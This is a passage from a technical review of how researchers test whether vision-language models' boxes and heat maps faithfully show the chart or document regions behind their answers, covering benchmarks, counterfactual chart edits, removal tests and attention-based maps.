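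Dashboards pose a similar problem within a single image. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VGD-Bench, built from 777 real dashboards and 2,167 requests such as "Find the highest bar in the lower right corner bar chart". The model returns one box and no separate answer. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a mean IoU of 23.6 out of 100 on full dashboards and 40.7 when given only the relevant chart. VGD-Net, which the team designed for this task, reached 57.1 on full dashboards by first selecting the chart and then searching inside it.

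Choosing the wrong chart explains only part of Gemini's difficulty. When asked for the chart alone, it drew a box with an IoU above 0.5 in 82% of cases. Given the right chart, it found the requested element in 44%. If those were the only two obstacles, it would have succeeded on about 36% of full dashboards, but it succeeded on 20%. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 14%, but the actual rate was 4%. Each element occupies a much smaller part of a full dashboard than of a single chart, so the same relative error in coordinates reduces the overlap more.

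In a small test on Misviz, a benchmark of misleading charts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a similarly low IoU of 13.1% when it had to locate whatever made the chart misleading. The model also had to recognize what was wrong with the chart, so the score reflects failures to recognize the problem as well as failures to locate it.

### Counting the mismatches

Document research has better numbers on answers and boxes together. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen general and specialized models, plus three they had trained themselves, on reports, slides, web pages and scanned documents. They counted a box as right if its IoU with the reference box was above 0.5. They report answer accuracy, box accuracy (as F1) and the share of questions where both were right.

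Subtracting the combined score from the answer score and from the box score gives a rough estimate of each kind of mismatch, rough because the answer and box scores allow partial credit and the combined score does not. MAPPET-8B in the table is Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the team's own data.

| Model and dataset | Right answer | Right box | Both right | Right answer, wrong box (estimate) | Right box, wrong answer (estimate) |
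|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, DocVQA | 72.9% | 41.8% | 29.3% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, SlideVQA | 73.2% | 30.6% | 22.4% | 51% | 8% |
| MAPPET-8B, DocVQA | 61.9% | 75.3% | 44.1% | 18% | 31% |
| MAPPET-8B, SlideVQA | 66.1% | 73.3% | 44.4% | 22% | 29% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest of the models without special training, marked the wrong region for roughly 60% of its right answers on DocVQA and 70% on SlideVQA. The reverse case became more common after training on boxes. MAPPET-8B marked the right region but gave the wrong answer on about three questions in ten, so a reader who took its boxes as a sign of correct answers would often be misled.

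The same numbers also provide a test of whether right boxes and right answers go together. If they were unrelated, Qwen3-VL-32B would get both right on 73.2% × 30.6% = 22.4% of the SlideVQA questions, which is exactly the reported rate. Across all seven test sets, the reported rate is within about two percentage points of chance. Partial credit could hide a modest link, but a strong one should still be visible. For this model, a good box seems to be little evidence that the answer is right. CoExVQA's boxes, by contrast, were much better for right answers than for wrong ones, but that system can read only what is inside its box.

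A second document study directly reports how often models give right answers with wrong evidence, and the rates are even higher. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on 719 questions about long documents, half of which had at least 34 pages. The questions come from CiteVQA, an earlier benchmark in which the model writes an answer and the coordinates of its evidence.

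The team counted evidence as wrong if the marked regions covered less than 60% of the necessary evidence elements and an AI judge rated their relevance below 4 out of 5. By that standard, 82% to 97% of right answers came with wrong evidence. The models found at most 8.1% of the necessary elements. Taken at face value, these results suggest that when open models answer questions about documents, they can rarely identify where the answers come from.

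### What a wrong box proves

When a model's box is scored as wrong, the model may have read the wrong part of the figure, read the right bar but given the wrong location for it, or given the right location in a format the scoring software did not expect.

If the scoring software reads Qwen3-VL's 0-to-1000 coordinates for the 2023 bar as pixels, a perfect box lands to the right of the bar, extends past the bottom of the image, and gets an IoU of zero. De Grandis and colleagues adapted their prompts and scoring to each model's format. The DRAGON and LongChart VQA prompts ask every model for pixel coordinates, which may have lowered the scores of models trained on a different scale.

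Small changes in the task can also alter the boxes considerably. On the ChartQA charts in *DRAGON*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average best match of 8.6 when it first listed the evidence and then boxed each item, and 35.7 when it drew boxes and then corrected them. In *DocAttriBench*, Qwen3-VL-2B had an average box F1 of about 8 when it had to answer and mark the evidence together, and 25 when it only had to mark the evidence. The lower scores therefore understate what these models could find.

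Liu and colleagues tested this possibility directly by letting the same six models cite their evidence in words. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the document and writes an answer, followed by exact quotes that support it. For a table or figure, it can quote a caption, cell or note.
2. A separate program divides every page into blocks such as paragraphs, tables and figures.
3. Another model converts each quote and an image of each block into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how similar they are.
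4. The software assigns each quote to a different block, choosing the combination with the highest total similarity. The outlines of those blocks become the highlighted regions.

With this method, the models found between 25.9% and 46.9% of the necessary evidence, compared with at most 8.1% when they wrote coordinates. The share of right answers with wrong evidence fell to between 39% and 65%. Answer quality changed by no more than 2.3 points for five of the models and fell by 6.2 points for the sixth, Qwen3-VL-8B.

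One model's outputs help explain the difference. When asked for coordinates, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B produced a usable box in only a third of its responses. In most of the others, it answered the question but described the location of the evidence in words, such as page numbers, section titles or table names. A person could have followed those descriptions, but the scoring software counted them as failures.

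The team checked whether the new method's added components explained its improvement. Moving each written box to the best-matching block on the same page raised recall only to between 5% and 23.5%, so imprecise boxes were a small part of the problem. Searching for blocks similar to the question, without using anything the model had written, found 23% to 29% of the evidence. The quotes found more for every model, though for some only by a few percentage points.

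A search that combined the question with the model's answer did much better and found 33% to 43%. For three of the six models, it outperformed the quotes. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models' language contains information about location. But an answer such as "gold-plated copper" may be enough to find the paragraph that mentions the alloy, however the model arrived at it. In that case, the search is a form of post-hoc attribution, and its success is weak evidence of what the model looked at.

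The quotes led to evidence that a search using only the question and answer missed. A model that quotes an obscure table row word for word has almost certainly read that row. But the model writes the quotes after the answer, so they cannot have influenced it, and the model may have based its answer on another passage.

The study therefore shows that many of the wrong boxes came from difficulty with coordinates. Such a box is weak evidence that the model missed the relevant passage. Other wrong boxes may have another cause, because the models still failed to cite more than half of the necessary evidence when they could use words. In most of these remaining failures, the model never quoted the evidence.

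The method is limited on charts because a model can quote the 300 printed above the 2023 bar but not the bar's height. In one of the team's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B described a chart instead of quoting from it, and the software matched the description to a heading on the previous page. The software also assigns a block to every quote, so even a quote the model invented gets a region, which may look reasonable.

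Models can learn to write coordinates well. The team reports results from the original CiteVQA study, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found 31.5% of the necessary evidence with written boxes and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9%. That study used more questions and a different judge, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those for the open models. Still, a wrong box from a model that usually writes accurate ones is better evidence of a reading error than the same box from Qwen3-VL-8B, which found 0.3% of the evidence.

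### What the reference boxes leave out

A model that writes perfect coordinates can still disagree with the annotators about what counts as evidence, and the annotators also disagree with one another. Iyengar and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 100 questions from each of two datasets. When the regions had to cover every step of the reasoning, annotators agreed on 87% of the ChartQA questions and 73% of the circuit questions. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.66 and 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The annotators chose among ready-made regions, so they disagreed about which parts of the figure mattered. Differences in how people draw boxes would add to this disagreement.

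Annotators have less to disagree about when the question is narrower. In VGD-Bench, where each request names a single element, a second annotator reviewed every box and the team revised only 5.7% of them. That low revision rate may overstate how well people would agree independently, because the reviewer could see the first annotator's box.

Some questions, like the one about the sales chart, have more than one good set of evidence. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may choose different but equally valid regions, especially when the reasoning has several steps. A model that marks the four printed numbers would score zero if the annotator had marked the bars.

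A training experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, using an AI judge to score its answers and the regions its quotes led to. The trained model cited 4.6 regions per response, up from 2.1, and a smaller share of them matched the annotations. Yet a different AI judge rated the model's evidence more relevant than before, including on the questions where it cited more regions. Many of the extra regions were probably useful evidence that the annotators had not marked.

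De Grandis and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by selecting their questions. They hid each block of a page in turn, measured how much less likely Qwen2.5-VL-7B became to produce the correct answer, and used the block with the largest effect as the reference box. They then discarded questions where the effect was weak or two blocks had similar effects. In 98.9% of a sample of the remaining DocVQA questions, the chosen block matched one that human annotators had marked.

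The references also matter to InternVL2.5-8B, which was not used to choose them. Hiding the reference block made the correct answer less likely for this model in 88.9% of the 1,600 examples tested. But the selection removes questions whose evidence is spread across a page or appears more than once, and both are true of the sales chart.

The boxes in *LongChart VQA* come from the software that drew the charts, so their positions are exact. But someone still has to decide which elements count as key information.

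Rectangles fit many parts of a figure poorly. If the sales chart were a line chart, a segment running 300 pixels across and 180 up would be about 350 pixels long. Drawn three pixels thick, it would fill only 2% of the rectangle around it, and the rest would be background or other lines. Targets in legends can be so thin that a small shift lowers the IoU even more than it does for a bar. A sample line might be 30 pixels wide and three high, and a box of the right size placed two pixels too low would have an IoU of only 0.2.

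Zhang and colleagues show similar cases, in which boxes that a person would accept score poorly because the target is small or elongated, so they also measure the distance between the centers of the two boxes. On single charts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 out of 100 on this measure but 41 on IoU. A box whose center is off by half the average size of a target would score 61. By this measure, many of Gemini's boxes were close to the right place even when they overlapped poorly with the target.

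Better shapes and fairer distance measures would make these scores more accurate, but the scores would still measure whether the model agrees with people about what justifies an answer. A marked region can be faithful without that agreement, as the imagined box around the human data in the CrossPanel question illustrates.

Agreement is not sufficient either. In *DRAGON*, a model could box every piece of evidence perfectly without working out an answer, so there would be no reasoning for its boxes to reflect. The training results in *DocAttriBench* also suggest this. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's box score on DocVQA from 14.6 to 75.3, while its answer accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.9%. The model became much better at marking the reference regions, with no sign in its answers that it was reading the pages any better.

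## How can one test whether the model used the region it marked?

If an answer depended on a region, changing what is in that region should change the answer. Researchers can test this by altering the figure and asking the same question again, without relying on annotators' opinions.

### Hiding the region, or everything else

In a removal test, the researcher hides the marked region. In a sufficiency test, the researcher keeps the region and hides everything else. Write R for the region, a for the model's original answer, and p(a | figure) for the probability the model gives that answer when it receives the figure and the question. Then:

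removal effect = p(a | whole figure) − p(a | figure without R)

sufficiency loss = p(a | whole figure) − p(a | R alone)

A region that fully accounts for the answer has a large removal effect and a sufficiency loss near zero. Both tests also work when the answer is wrong. For example, if a model answered "2024" because it misread the 240, hiding the 240 should make "2024" less likely.

A patch anywhere on a figure might disturb a model, so the removal test needs a control. The researcher hides a region C of equal area elsewhere and compares the two results:

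controlled effect = p(a | figure without C) − p(a | figure without R)

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy when patches hide the evidence for a question with its accuracy when they hide an equal area elsewhere. The test used 524 questions from V* and TreeBench, two benchmarks of fine detail in photographs. The evidence patches covered the benchmarks' evidence boxes, not regions the model had marked. Accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence hidden and 59.2% with the control patches. The control patches lowered accuracy by only about one point compared with the untouched images, so patching alone had little effect. The gap between the two conditions was 38.7 points on V*, where each question concerns a single small object, and 12.6 points on TreeBench.

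The sufficiency test works poorly for comparisons. An exact box around the 2023 bar leaves out the year printed below it, so a model that sees only the box cannot name the year, even if it used the bar to answer originally. If the researcher extends the box to include the label, 2023 is the only year in view, so the model will probably answer "2023" however it read the full chart.

The same model must also mark the region and answer the question. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, various models mark a region and a single fixed model answers from the crop. Across the marking models, average IoU correlated with answer accuracy at 0.98. Better boxes evidently preserve more of the information needed to answer. But the answering model saw only the crop, so its accuracy isn't evidence of what the marking model used.

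### When the same fact appears twice

Suppose a model gives "2023" a probability of 0.90 on the intact sales chart, and a researcher paints parts of the chart white to match the background.

| What the researcher hides | Probability of "2023" | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | n/a |
| The 2023 bar | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The printed 300 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The bar and the number each look irrelevant when removed alone, because the model can answer from the other. With both removed, accuracy is 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four years, so together they account for nearly all of the model's accuracy above chance. A box around only the bar or only the number would therefore fail the removal test.

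The effect of hiding an element also depends on what is already hidden. Hiding the number lowers the probability by 0.02 when the chart is intact, but by 0.58 when the bar is already hidden. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be hidden gives each element 0.30, known in game theory as its Shapley value. This average divides the credit fairly, but it would be the same if hiding either element alone had lowered the probability to 0.60, even though the model would then depend on the elements in a very different way. Calculating it also takes many runs, because four bars and four numbers can be hidden in 256 combinations.

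Even all 256 results would show only what the model does when something is missing. A model that reads the printed number whenever there is one, and the bars only when there isn't, would produce the same table without using the bars on the intact chart. To find out which source the model follows, the researcher has to make the bar and the number disagree, for example by halving the 2023 bar and leaving the 300 above it. Only a model that compares heights should then switch its answer to 2024.

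Collecting more ordinary charts does not solve this problem, because the two cues nearly always agree in them. Wang (2026) proved in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* that if two cues disagree in a fraction ε of charts, an auditor who sees a model's answers on m charts has a worst-case chance of at least (1 − mε)/2 of misjudging which cue the model uses. If the cues disagree in one chart in 10,000 and the auditor sees 1,000 charts, this chance is at least 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When printed values always match their bars, ε is zero and the worst-case chance is 50% for any sample size.

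Deliberate edits are much more efficient. With n pairs of charts that differ only in one cue, the chance of misjudging whether the model uses that cue is at most exp(−nδ²/2), where δ is the difference between 50% and the rate of correct responses for a model that does use it. If such a model's answers change in the right direction 70% of the time, δ is 0.2, and 200 pairs bring the chance of error below 2%.

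### Is a masked chart a fair test?

If covering part of a chart with a gray rectangle changes the model's answer, the rectangle may have hidden evidence the model needed, or it may have changed the answer simply because it looks unusual. Few charts in a model's training data have gray rectangles over their bars.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this objection into their definition of faithfulness. The paper concerns text models, but the definition applies more widely. It has two conditions, relative to a chosen set of interventions:

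- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ, so that |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the model's training covered inputs altered in this way.

Their own language model meets the second condition because it learned by filling in masked words, so a missing word is a routine input. Most multimodal models have had no comparable training with masked charts. Under a strict reading of the definition, the drop to 0.30 on the sales chart would not count as evidence.

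That seems too strict when a control shows how much harm patches do by themselves, as in the V* and TreeBench experiment. But a control patch over blank background can't reproduce every side effect of a patch over a bar, which changes the chart instead of just hiding information. A gray rectangle that exactly covers the 2023 bar has the same 60-by-300-pixel shape, so the model can still compare heights and find that the gray "bar" is the tallest. Painting the bar white leaves an empty slot that looks like a year with no sales.

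An image editor can remove an object from a photograph and fill the gap with plausible background. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a set of photographs edited this way, each with one object removed. The team rejected an edit if more than 20% of the pixels had changed, or if less than half of the changed area lay on the named object. After all the filters, 2,841 of 8,000 candidates from one source and 2,466 of 6,000 from another remained. As a control, the same editor reproduced images without removing anything. Removing objects shifted the answers of eight open models more than this reproduction did, so traces left by the editor do not explain the whole effect.

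### Redrawing the chart

Charts allow a better solution because software draws them from data. If someone changes the 2023 figure from 300 to 200 and redraws the sales chart, the result is an ordinary bar chart with no patch, like the many that models encounter in training. The correct answer is now 2024, so a model that merely makes an error after the change will not pass.

When a chart is redrawn, the bar and its printed value change together, so the redundancy problem remains. The researcher can leave out the printed values, as many published charts do. A correct answer would then show that the model can compare heights, but not that it did so when the numbers were present. Only a chart whose bars contradict its printed values separates the two sources directly, and such charts are rare outside experiments. Researchers must therefore choose between a natural-looking chart and one that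 isolates a single cue.

Legends avoid much of this difficulty because software can change a legend without changing the data. For *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 base charts of seven types, including line, bar, pie and scatter charts, and edited their legends in two ways. Preserving edits, such as reordering or shrinking the legend, keep the link between labels and marks, so the correct answer stays the same. Altering edits, such as swapping two entries, change that link, so the model has to follow the new legend.

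The benchmark also has questions for each stage of reading. To get the value of "Finance" in 2015, a reader has to find Finance in the legend, match it to the right marks and read off the value. Other questions add a reasoning step, such as comparing two series. The model answers each question separately, and a chain of questions counts as correct only if every answer in it is right.

| Model | Single questions | Whole chains | Consistent on preserving edits | Updates on altering edits |
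|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83.81% | 52.43% | 76.94% | 80.22% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.62% | 29.15% | 64.77% | 57.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.82% | 30.96% | 55.76% | 58.77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.19% | 21.25% | 61.15% | 30.95% |

GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly on 61.15% of preserving edits, which leave the correct answer unchanged, but on only 30.95% of altering edits, which change it. GPT-5.6-sol did slightly better on altering edits than on preserving ones, so altering edits are not harder for every model. GPT-4.1-mini therefore seems to get many of its answers without following the legend. However, one of the altering edits makes colors more similar, which could hurt a model with weaker vision.

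The chain score does not show how often GPT-5.6-sol answered the reasoning question correctly after failing an earlier step. The model answered 74.16% of reasoning questions correctly overall, and 84.85% when it had answered all the earlier questions in the chain correctly. If these figures and the chain score cover the same questions, it was right about 57% of the time after failing an earlier step. In some of these cases, the wording of the earlier questions may have caused the failure. In others, the model probably guessed the right answer or reached it by a route the chain does not cover.

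Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B can answer a question about a chart's lines from the order of its legend. They asked the model where a series ranked in a chart and rotated the order of the legend entries, leaving everything else fixed. When the series' place in the legend matched its visual rank, 58% of answers were correct. When it did not, 30% were correct and 36% gave the legend position. If the model gave the legend position and then drew a box around the right line, the box would be plausible but not faithful, because the answer came from the legend.

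In a further experiment, the legend entry needed for the answer was missing but others remained, and the same model responded that it could not answer in only 2% of the unanswerable cases. Researchers scoring removal tests therefore can't rely on refusals to show that a removal mattered. They need to compare probabilities, or accuracy over many questions.

In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied redrawing to many kinds of published charts. They started with 440 questions about 321 charts from three benchmarks. A multimodal model wrote data and code to reproduce each chart, compared the result with the original and revised it up to five times. People reviewed difficult cases. Software then drew ten versions of each chart with new data and calculated the new answers. The team also tested models on a redrawn chart with the original data to check whether redrawing alone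 made the task easier or harder.

The table shows average accuracy for nine commercial and six open models.

| Benchmark and models | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, commercial | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| ChartQA, open | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% |
| CharXiv, commercial | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| CharXiv, open | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| ChartMuseum, commercial | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
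| ChartMuseum, open | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% |

On ChartMuseum, changing the charts' data lowered the commercial models' accuracy by 12 points, while redrawing the charts with the same data had almost no effect. These averages include questions the models had answered incorrectly on the original charts, so the team also looked only at questions each model had first answered correctly. On those questions in ChartMuseum, commercial models gave the correct new answer in 57.9% of cases, a new but wrong answer in 32.7%, and the old answer in 9.4%. For open models, the shares were 41.0%, 43.2% and 15.8%. On ChartQA, commercial models repeated the old answer in only 0.5% of cases.

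Repeating the old answer after the chart changes is the clearest sign that a model did not follow the figure. In most failures, though, the model changed its answer but misread the new chart. Some failures, though probably not most, occurred because the model had answered correctly on the original chart by luck. Five GPT models failed 321 times in total on ChartMuseum questions they had first answered correctly, and 216 of these failures recurred in both of two further runs.

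In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named watching TV as the longest-lasting "time waster" in a chart of activities by age, and gave the same answer after the data changed. Its explanation for the new chart fitted the old one better. Jiang and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorized the chart, but they cannot rule out a visual mistake. If the model had boxed the TV band both times, readers could easily have taken the box as evidence that it had read the new chart.

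Unlike the legend edits, these changes affect data throughout a chart, so they show that an answer depends on the figure but not which part it depends on.

### Blurring what the question mentions

A photograph can't be redrawn from a data table. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, instead blurred the part of the image that the question was about. The study covered six open models and three main benchmarks: POPE and MMVP, which consist of photographs, and HallusionBench, which also includes charts and diagrams. Software extracted the main noun phrase from each question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?", and a separate detector found the object.

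The study's Visual Sensitivity Index compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after blurring:

VSI = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability of token w with the clear image and q(w) its probability with the blurred one. An index of zero means the blur had no effect. Zhang counts a case as insensitive if the index is below 0.05. With only two possible answers, a fall from 0.90 to 0.79 would score 0.043 and still count as insensitive, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 would score about 0.8.

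Models were insensitive in between 40% and 97% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In a sample of 200 images, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring the relevant region in about 42% of cases, but to blurring the whole image in only 6%. The model was therefore using the image, but often in a way that did not depend on the sharpness of that region.

Zhang also tested whether the vision encoder had failed to register the blur. For 83 insensitive cases, a simple classifier used the output of each model's encoder to tell blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy. The model's most likely next token changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output contains the information, but the language model often fails to pass it on to the answer.

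The data do not fully support that conclusion. Detecting a blur with a classifier does not show that the evidence is gone. A blurred dog can still be recognizable, and then the answer should stay the same. The answer may also stay the same because the image contains the same information elsewhere. Hiding only the bar on the sales chart, which lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, would score just 0.002. Many POPE questions ask about objects that are not in the photograph, so there is no evidence to blur. Insensitivity also did not always go with more mistakes. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 15% of the fifth of cases where it was least sensitive and 25% of the fifth where it was most sensitive.

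The method is weakest on charts. The detector found no region for about 19% of HallusionBench questions, mostly ones about charts, and the software then blurred the whole image. Even a perfect detector would have trouble with "Which year had the highest sales?", because the evidence is spread over several bars.

### Testing the highlight itself

The legend edits, the redrawn charts and the blurring experiments all test how answers depend on the figure. In each case the researchers or their software chose what to change, and nobody recorded a region that the model had marked. A model could respond correctly to every edit and still draw all its boxes around the title. A test of the highlight has to include the highlight:

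1. Give the model the chart and question, and record its answer, the probability of that answer and the region it marks.
2. Redraw the chart with a change inside the marked region.
3. Redraw the original chart with a change of equal visible size outside the region.
4. Ask the same question about both new charts and compare how far the probability moves.

Wang defines a score for this experiment, the causal evidence score:

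CES = |f(I) − f(I_E)| − |f(I) − f(I_C)|

f is the probability the model reports, I is the original chart, I_E is the chart with the marked evidence changed, and I_C is the chart with the control change. A positive average means changing the marked evidence affected the reported probability more than the control change did.

The result can depend on the choice of control. Suppose a model boxes the 2023 bar and its number. Lowering 2023 by 100, to 200, might cut the probability of "2023" from 0.90 to 0.05, while lowering 2021 by 100, to 20, might leave it at 0.89. The score would be 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84. But raising 2024 by 100, to 340, might also cut the probability to 0.05, and using that change as the control would give a score of zero. The box marks something the answer depended on but leaves out a bar that mattered just as much. For comparison questions, researchers should test control changes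 in several places and report each result separately.

*DocTrace* (2026) reports a version of the experiment that hides regions instead of redrawing them. Its system answers questions about long documents and records which blocks of the page support each answer. Among answers that were originally correct, hiding the cited blocks changed 264 of 319 (82.8%), while hiding the same number of uncited blocks changed 30 of 313 (9.6%). This is good evidence that the answers depend on the cited content. A stricter control would hide uncited blocks that also look relevant, since many uncited blocks in a long document have nothing to do with the question.

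Indrehus and colleagues report a similar contrast for CoExVQA. Blanking patches inside the system's heat map caused a sharp drop, while blanking 90% of the patches outside it had little effect. This contrast was likely, since CoExVQA can read only what is inside its crop.

The object-removal study on photographs, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, scores many examples at once. It reports the correlation between how far removing an object shifted the answer's probabilities and whether the model's written explanation mentioned that object. Models sometimes left out objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned others whose removal had little. Explanations written after the answer tracked these effects better than reasoning written before it. Order alone is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, since text written too late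 to influence an answer can still name what the answer depended on. Researchers could use the same correlation for boxes by recording whether the box covers the removed object.

Wang ran the full experiment with seven models on candlestick charts of market prices. Each "candle" shows the opening, closing, highest and lowest price for one period, often with a bar below it for the volume traded. The models estimated the probability that the price would rise and named the regions that supported their forecast. Software then changed the prices or volumes in those regions and redrew the chart. For example, it could lower the final closing price and shrink the final volume bar, which turns a rise above the recent price range into a failed one. As a control, Wang also tested a change of matching visual size in an irrelevant part of the chart.

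| Model | Causal evidence score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | 0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.3 | −0.003 |
| InternVL3-8B | −0.003 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | −0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.018 |

At best, changing the evidence a model had named moved its forecast 1.4 percentage points more than changing something irrelevant. The commercial models had only 300 pairs of edits each, enough to reliably detect a score of about 0.011, so they may be slightly faithful. The open models had 2,000 pairs each and a detection limit of about 0.004. Wang treats all three open models' scores as zero, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score is negative and well beyond that limit, which suggests that irrelevant changes affected it slightly more than changes to the evidence it had named.

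A score near zero can mean that the model marked the wrong region, or that its answer did not depend on any small region. The second explanation probably accounts for much of this result. In a related test, pairs of charts differed only in a pattern that traders treat as a signal, and the open models gave identical probabilities for 86% to 96% of the pairs. The patterns were visible, since the probabilities from a model trained for the task moved in the expected direction far more often than chance. All seven models without that training instead gave higher probabilities when past prices had been rising, a trend that runs across the whole chart. When models named the last few candles as evidence, the explanation was plausible but did not describe how they made their forecasts.

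Forecasting a price also differs from reading a chart because the correct answer is not in the figure. Models may mark regions more faithfully on questions the figure can answer, such as which bar is highest. The redrawing software from *CHARTOGRAPHER* already handles ordinary chart questions, so researchers could test this by recording the model's boxes and changing one element at a time.

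## Do heat maps computed from the model's internals show what it used?

Many models write coordinates badly, so a wrong box may reveal little about what they read. With an open model, researchers can instead compute a heat map from the numbers inside the model as it processes the figure. Every kind of map rests on an assumption about which of the model's billions of numbers matter, so a map is not necessarily better evidence than a box, even though it comes from the model's own computation.

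### How the maps are made

The simplest maps use attention. As the language model processes a word, each attention head gives a weight to every token the word can draw on, and these weights add up to one. To map the "2023" in an answer about the sales chart, software collects the weights on the image tokens, averages them over heads and layers, and colors each part of the chart by its average weight. This assumes that tokens with large weights had a large influence.

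A heat map of attention weights can fail to show what the model used, because an attention head passes on each token's content multiplied by its weight, and the map shows only the weight. For example, a background token with a weight of 0.50 and content of size 0.1 contributes 0.05, while a token over the printed number 300 with a weight of 0.10 and content of size 2 contributes 0.20. The map would color the background token five times as strongly, although it contributed a quarter as much. Later layers may also not use what a head passed on.

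Gradient maps measure how much a tiny change inside the model would change its output. Some methods combine gradients with attention. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, compute the importance of an image patch p to a word q as

M(q, p) = Σₖ Σₕ Aₖₕ(q, p) · max(0, ∂y / ∂Aₖₕ(q, p))

where Aₖₕ(q, p) is the attention weight from the word to the patch in head h of layer k, and y is a score for the model's output. The fraction is the gradient, or how fast y would rise if that weight grew. Suppose one head gives a patch of the 2023 bar a weight of 0.40 with a gradient of 0.1, and another gives it a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 4. Their contributions are 0.04 and 0.20, so the head with the smaller weight counts five times as much.

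Gradient maps assume that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of a large one. If a model can read either the 2023 bar or the number above it, a small change to one may barely affect y, even though the model couldn't answer if both were removed. The formula also discards negative gradients. If more attention to the 2024 bar lowers the score for "2023", the map won't highlight the 2024 bar, even if the model compared the two bars.

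The remaining approach, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to hide parts of the image and measure how the answer's probability changes. The basic version, occlusion, repeats a removal test across the figure, covering one cell of a grid at a time. It assumes that a masked figure is a fair input and that each cell matters independently of the others. When hiding either the 2023 bar or its printed number lowers the probability by only 0.02, an occlusion map of the chart will be almost blank. Methods that hide many parts together can avoid this problem, but choosing those parts requires a search or an optimization.

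### A model reading charts

Dong and Crisan used their formula to examine how four open models read charts. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Janus-Pro, and ChartGemma, which has 3 billion parameters and special training on chart questions. The questions came from Mini-VLAT, a short test of how well people read charts, with one question for each of twelve chart types. For example, the models had to find the average internet speed in Japan from a bar chart, and how much the price of oil rose between April and August 2020 from a line chart. They wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and a number counted as correct if it was within 2 of the true value.

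Over ten runs of the twelve questions, ChartGemma averaged 58% correct, Janus-Pro-7B 41%, Janus-Pro-1B 33% and LLaVA-1.5 20%. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 78% and GPT-4o 93%, although Dong and Crisan describe ChartGemma as on par with much larger commercial models. The heat maps cover only the open models because computing them requires access to a model's weights.

On the bar chart, all four models linked the words "speed" and "Japan" to the same words printed on the chart. Only ChartGemma also gave high importance to Japan's bar, and it alone answered correctly. In other cases, ChartGemma's map did not match its answer.

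| Chart and question | What ChartGemma's map highlighted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart: internet speed in Japan | Japan's bar | Right |
| Scatter plot: how height relates to weight | A line along the upward trend | Right |
| Stacked bar chart: cost of peanuts in Seoul | The peanut segment of Seoul's bar | Wrong |
| Bubble chart: metro system with the most stations | Shanghai, the correct city | "Beijing" |
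| Stacked area chart: ratio between girls' names in 2012 | The values for those names in 2012 | Wrong |

ChartGemma may have found Shanghai in the bubble chart and then lost that information before it answered, or something the map does not capture may have produced "Beijing". Swapping the sizes of the two bubbles and asking again would help distinguish these explanations, but Dong and Crisan examined the maps without altering the charts. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports similar cases with questions about differences between images, in which attention fell on the right region but the model's text gave the wrong attribute. The paper interprets this as the model overriding what it had seen, though the model may simply have misread the region.

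The cases of agreement are also hard to interpret. Each map belongs to one word of the question or to a separator token just before the answer. When the map for the word "Japan" highlights the label "Japan", the model may only have matched two copies of the same word. The score y is also not specific to the answer, because Dong and Crisan define it as the sum of the highest raw next-token scores at every position in the image and question. The gradients therefore reflect predictions the model makes long before it answers.

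The heat map also depends on which layer it is computed from. On the pie chart, ChartGemma's layer 9 map highlighted the outline of the pie, layer 11 highlighted text, and layer 13 highlighted the Samsung wedge. Dong and Crisan found that layer 13 generally gave the clearest maps, and they had to select a representative map to compare with sketches people had drawn while answering similar questions. Choosing the map that makes the most sense to a person favors plausibility, even if another layer had more influence on the answer.

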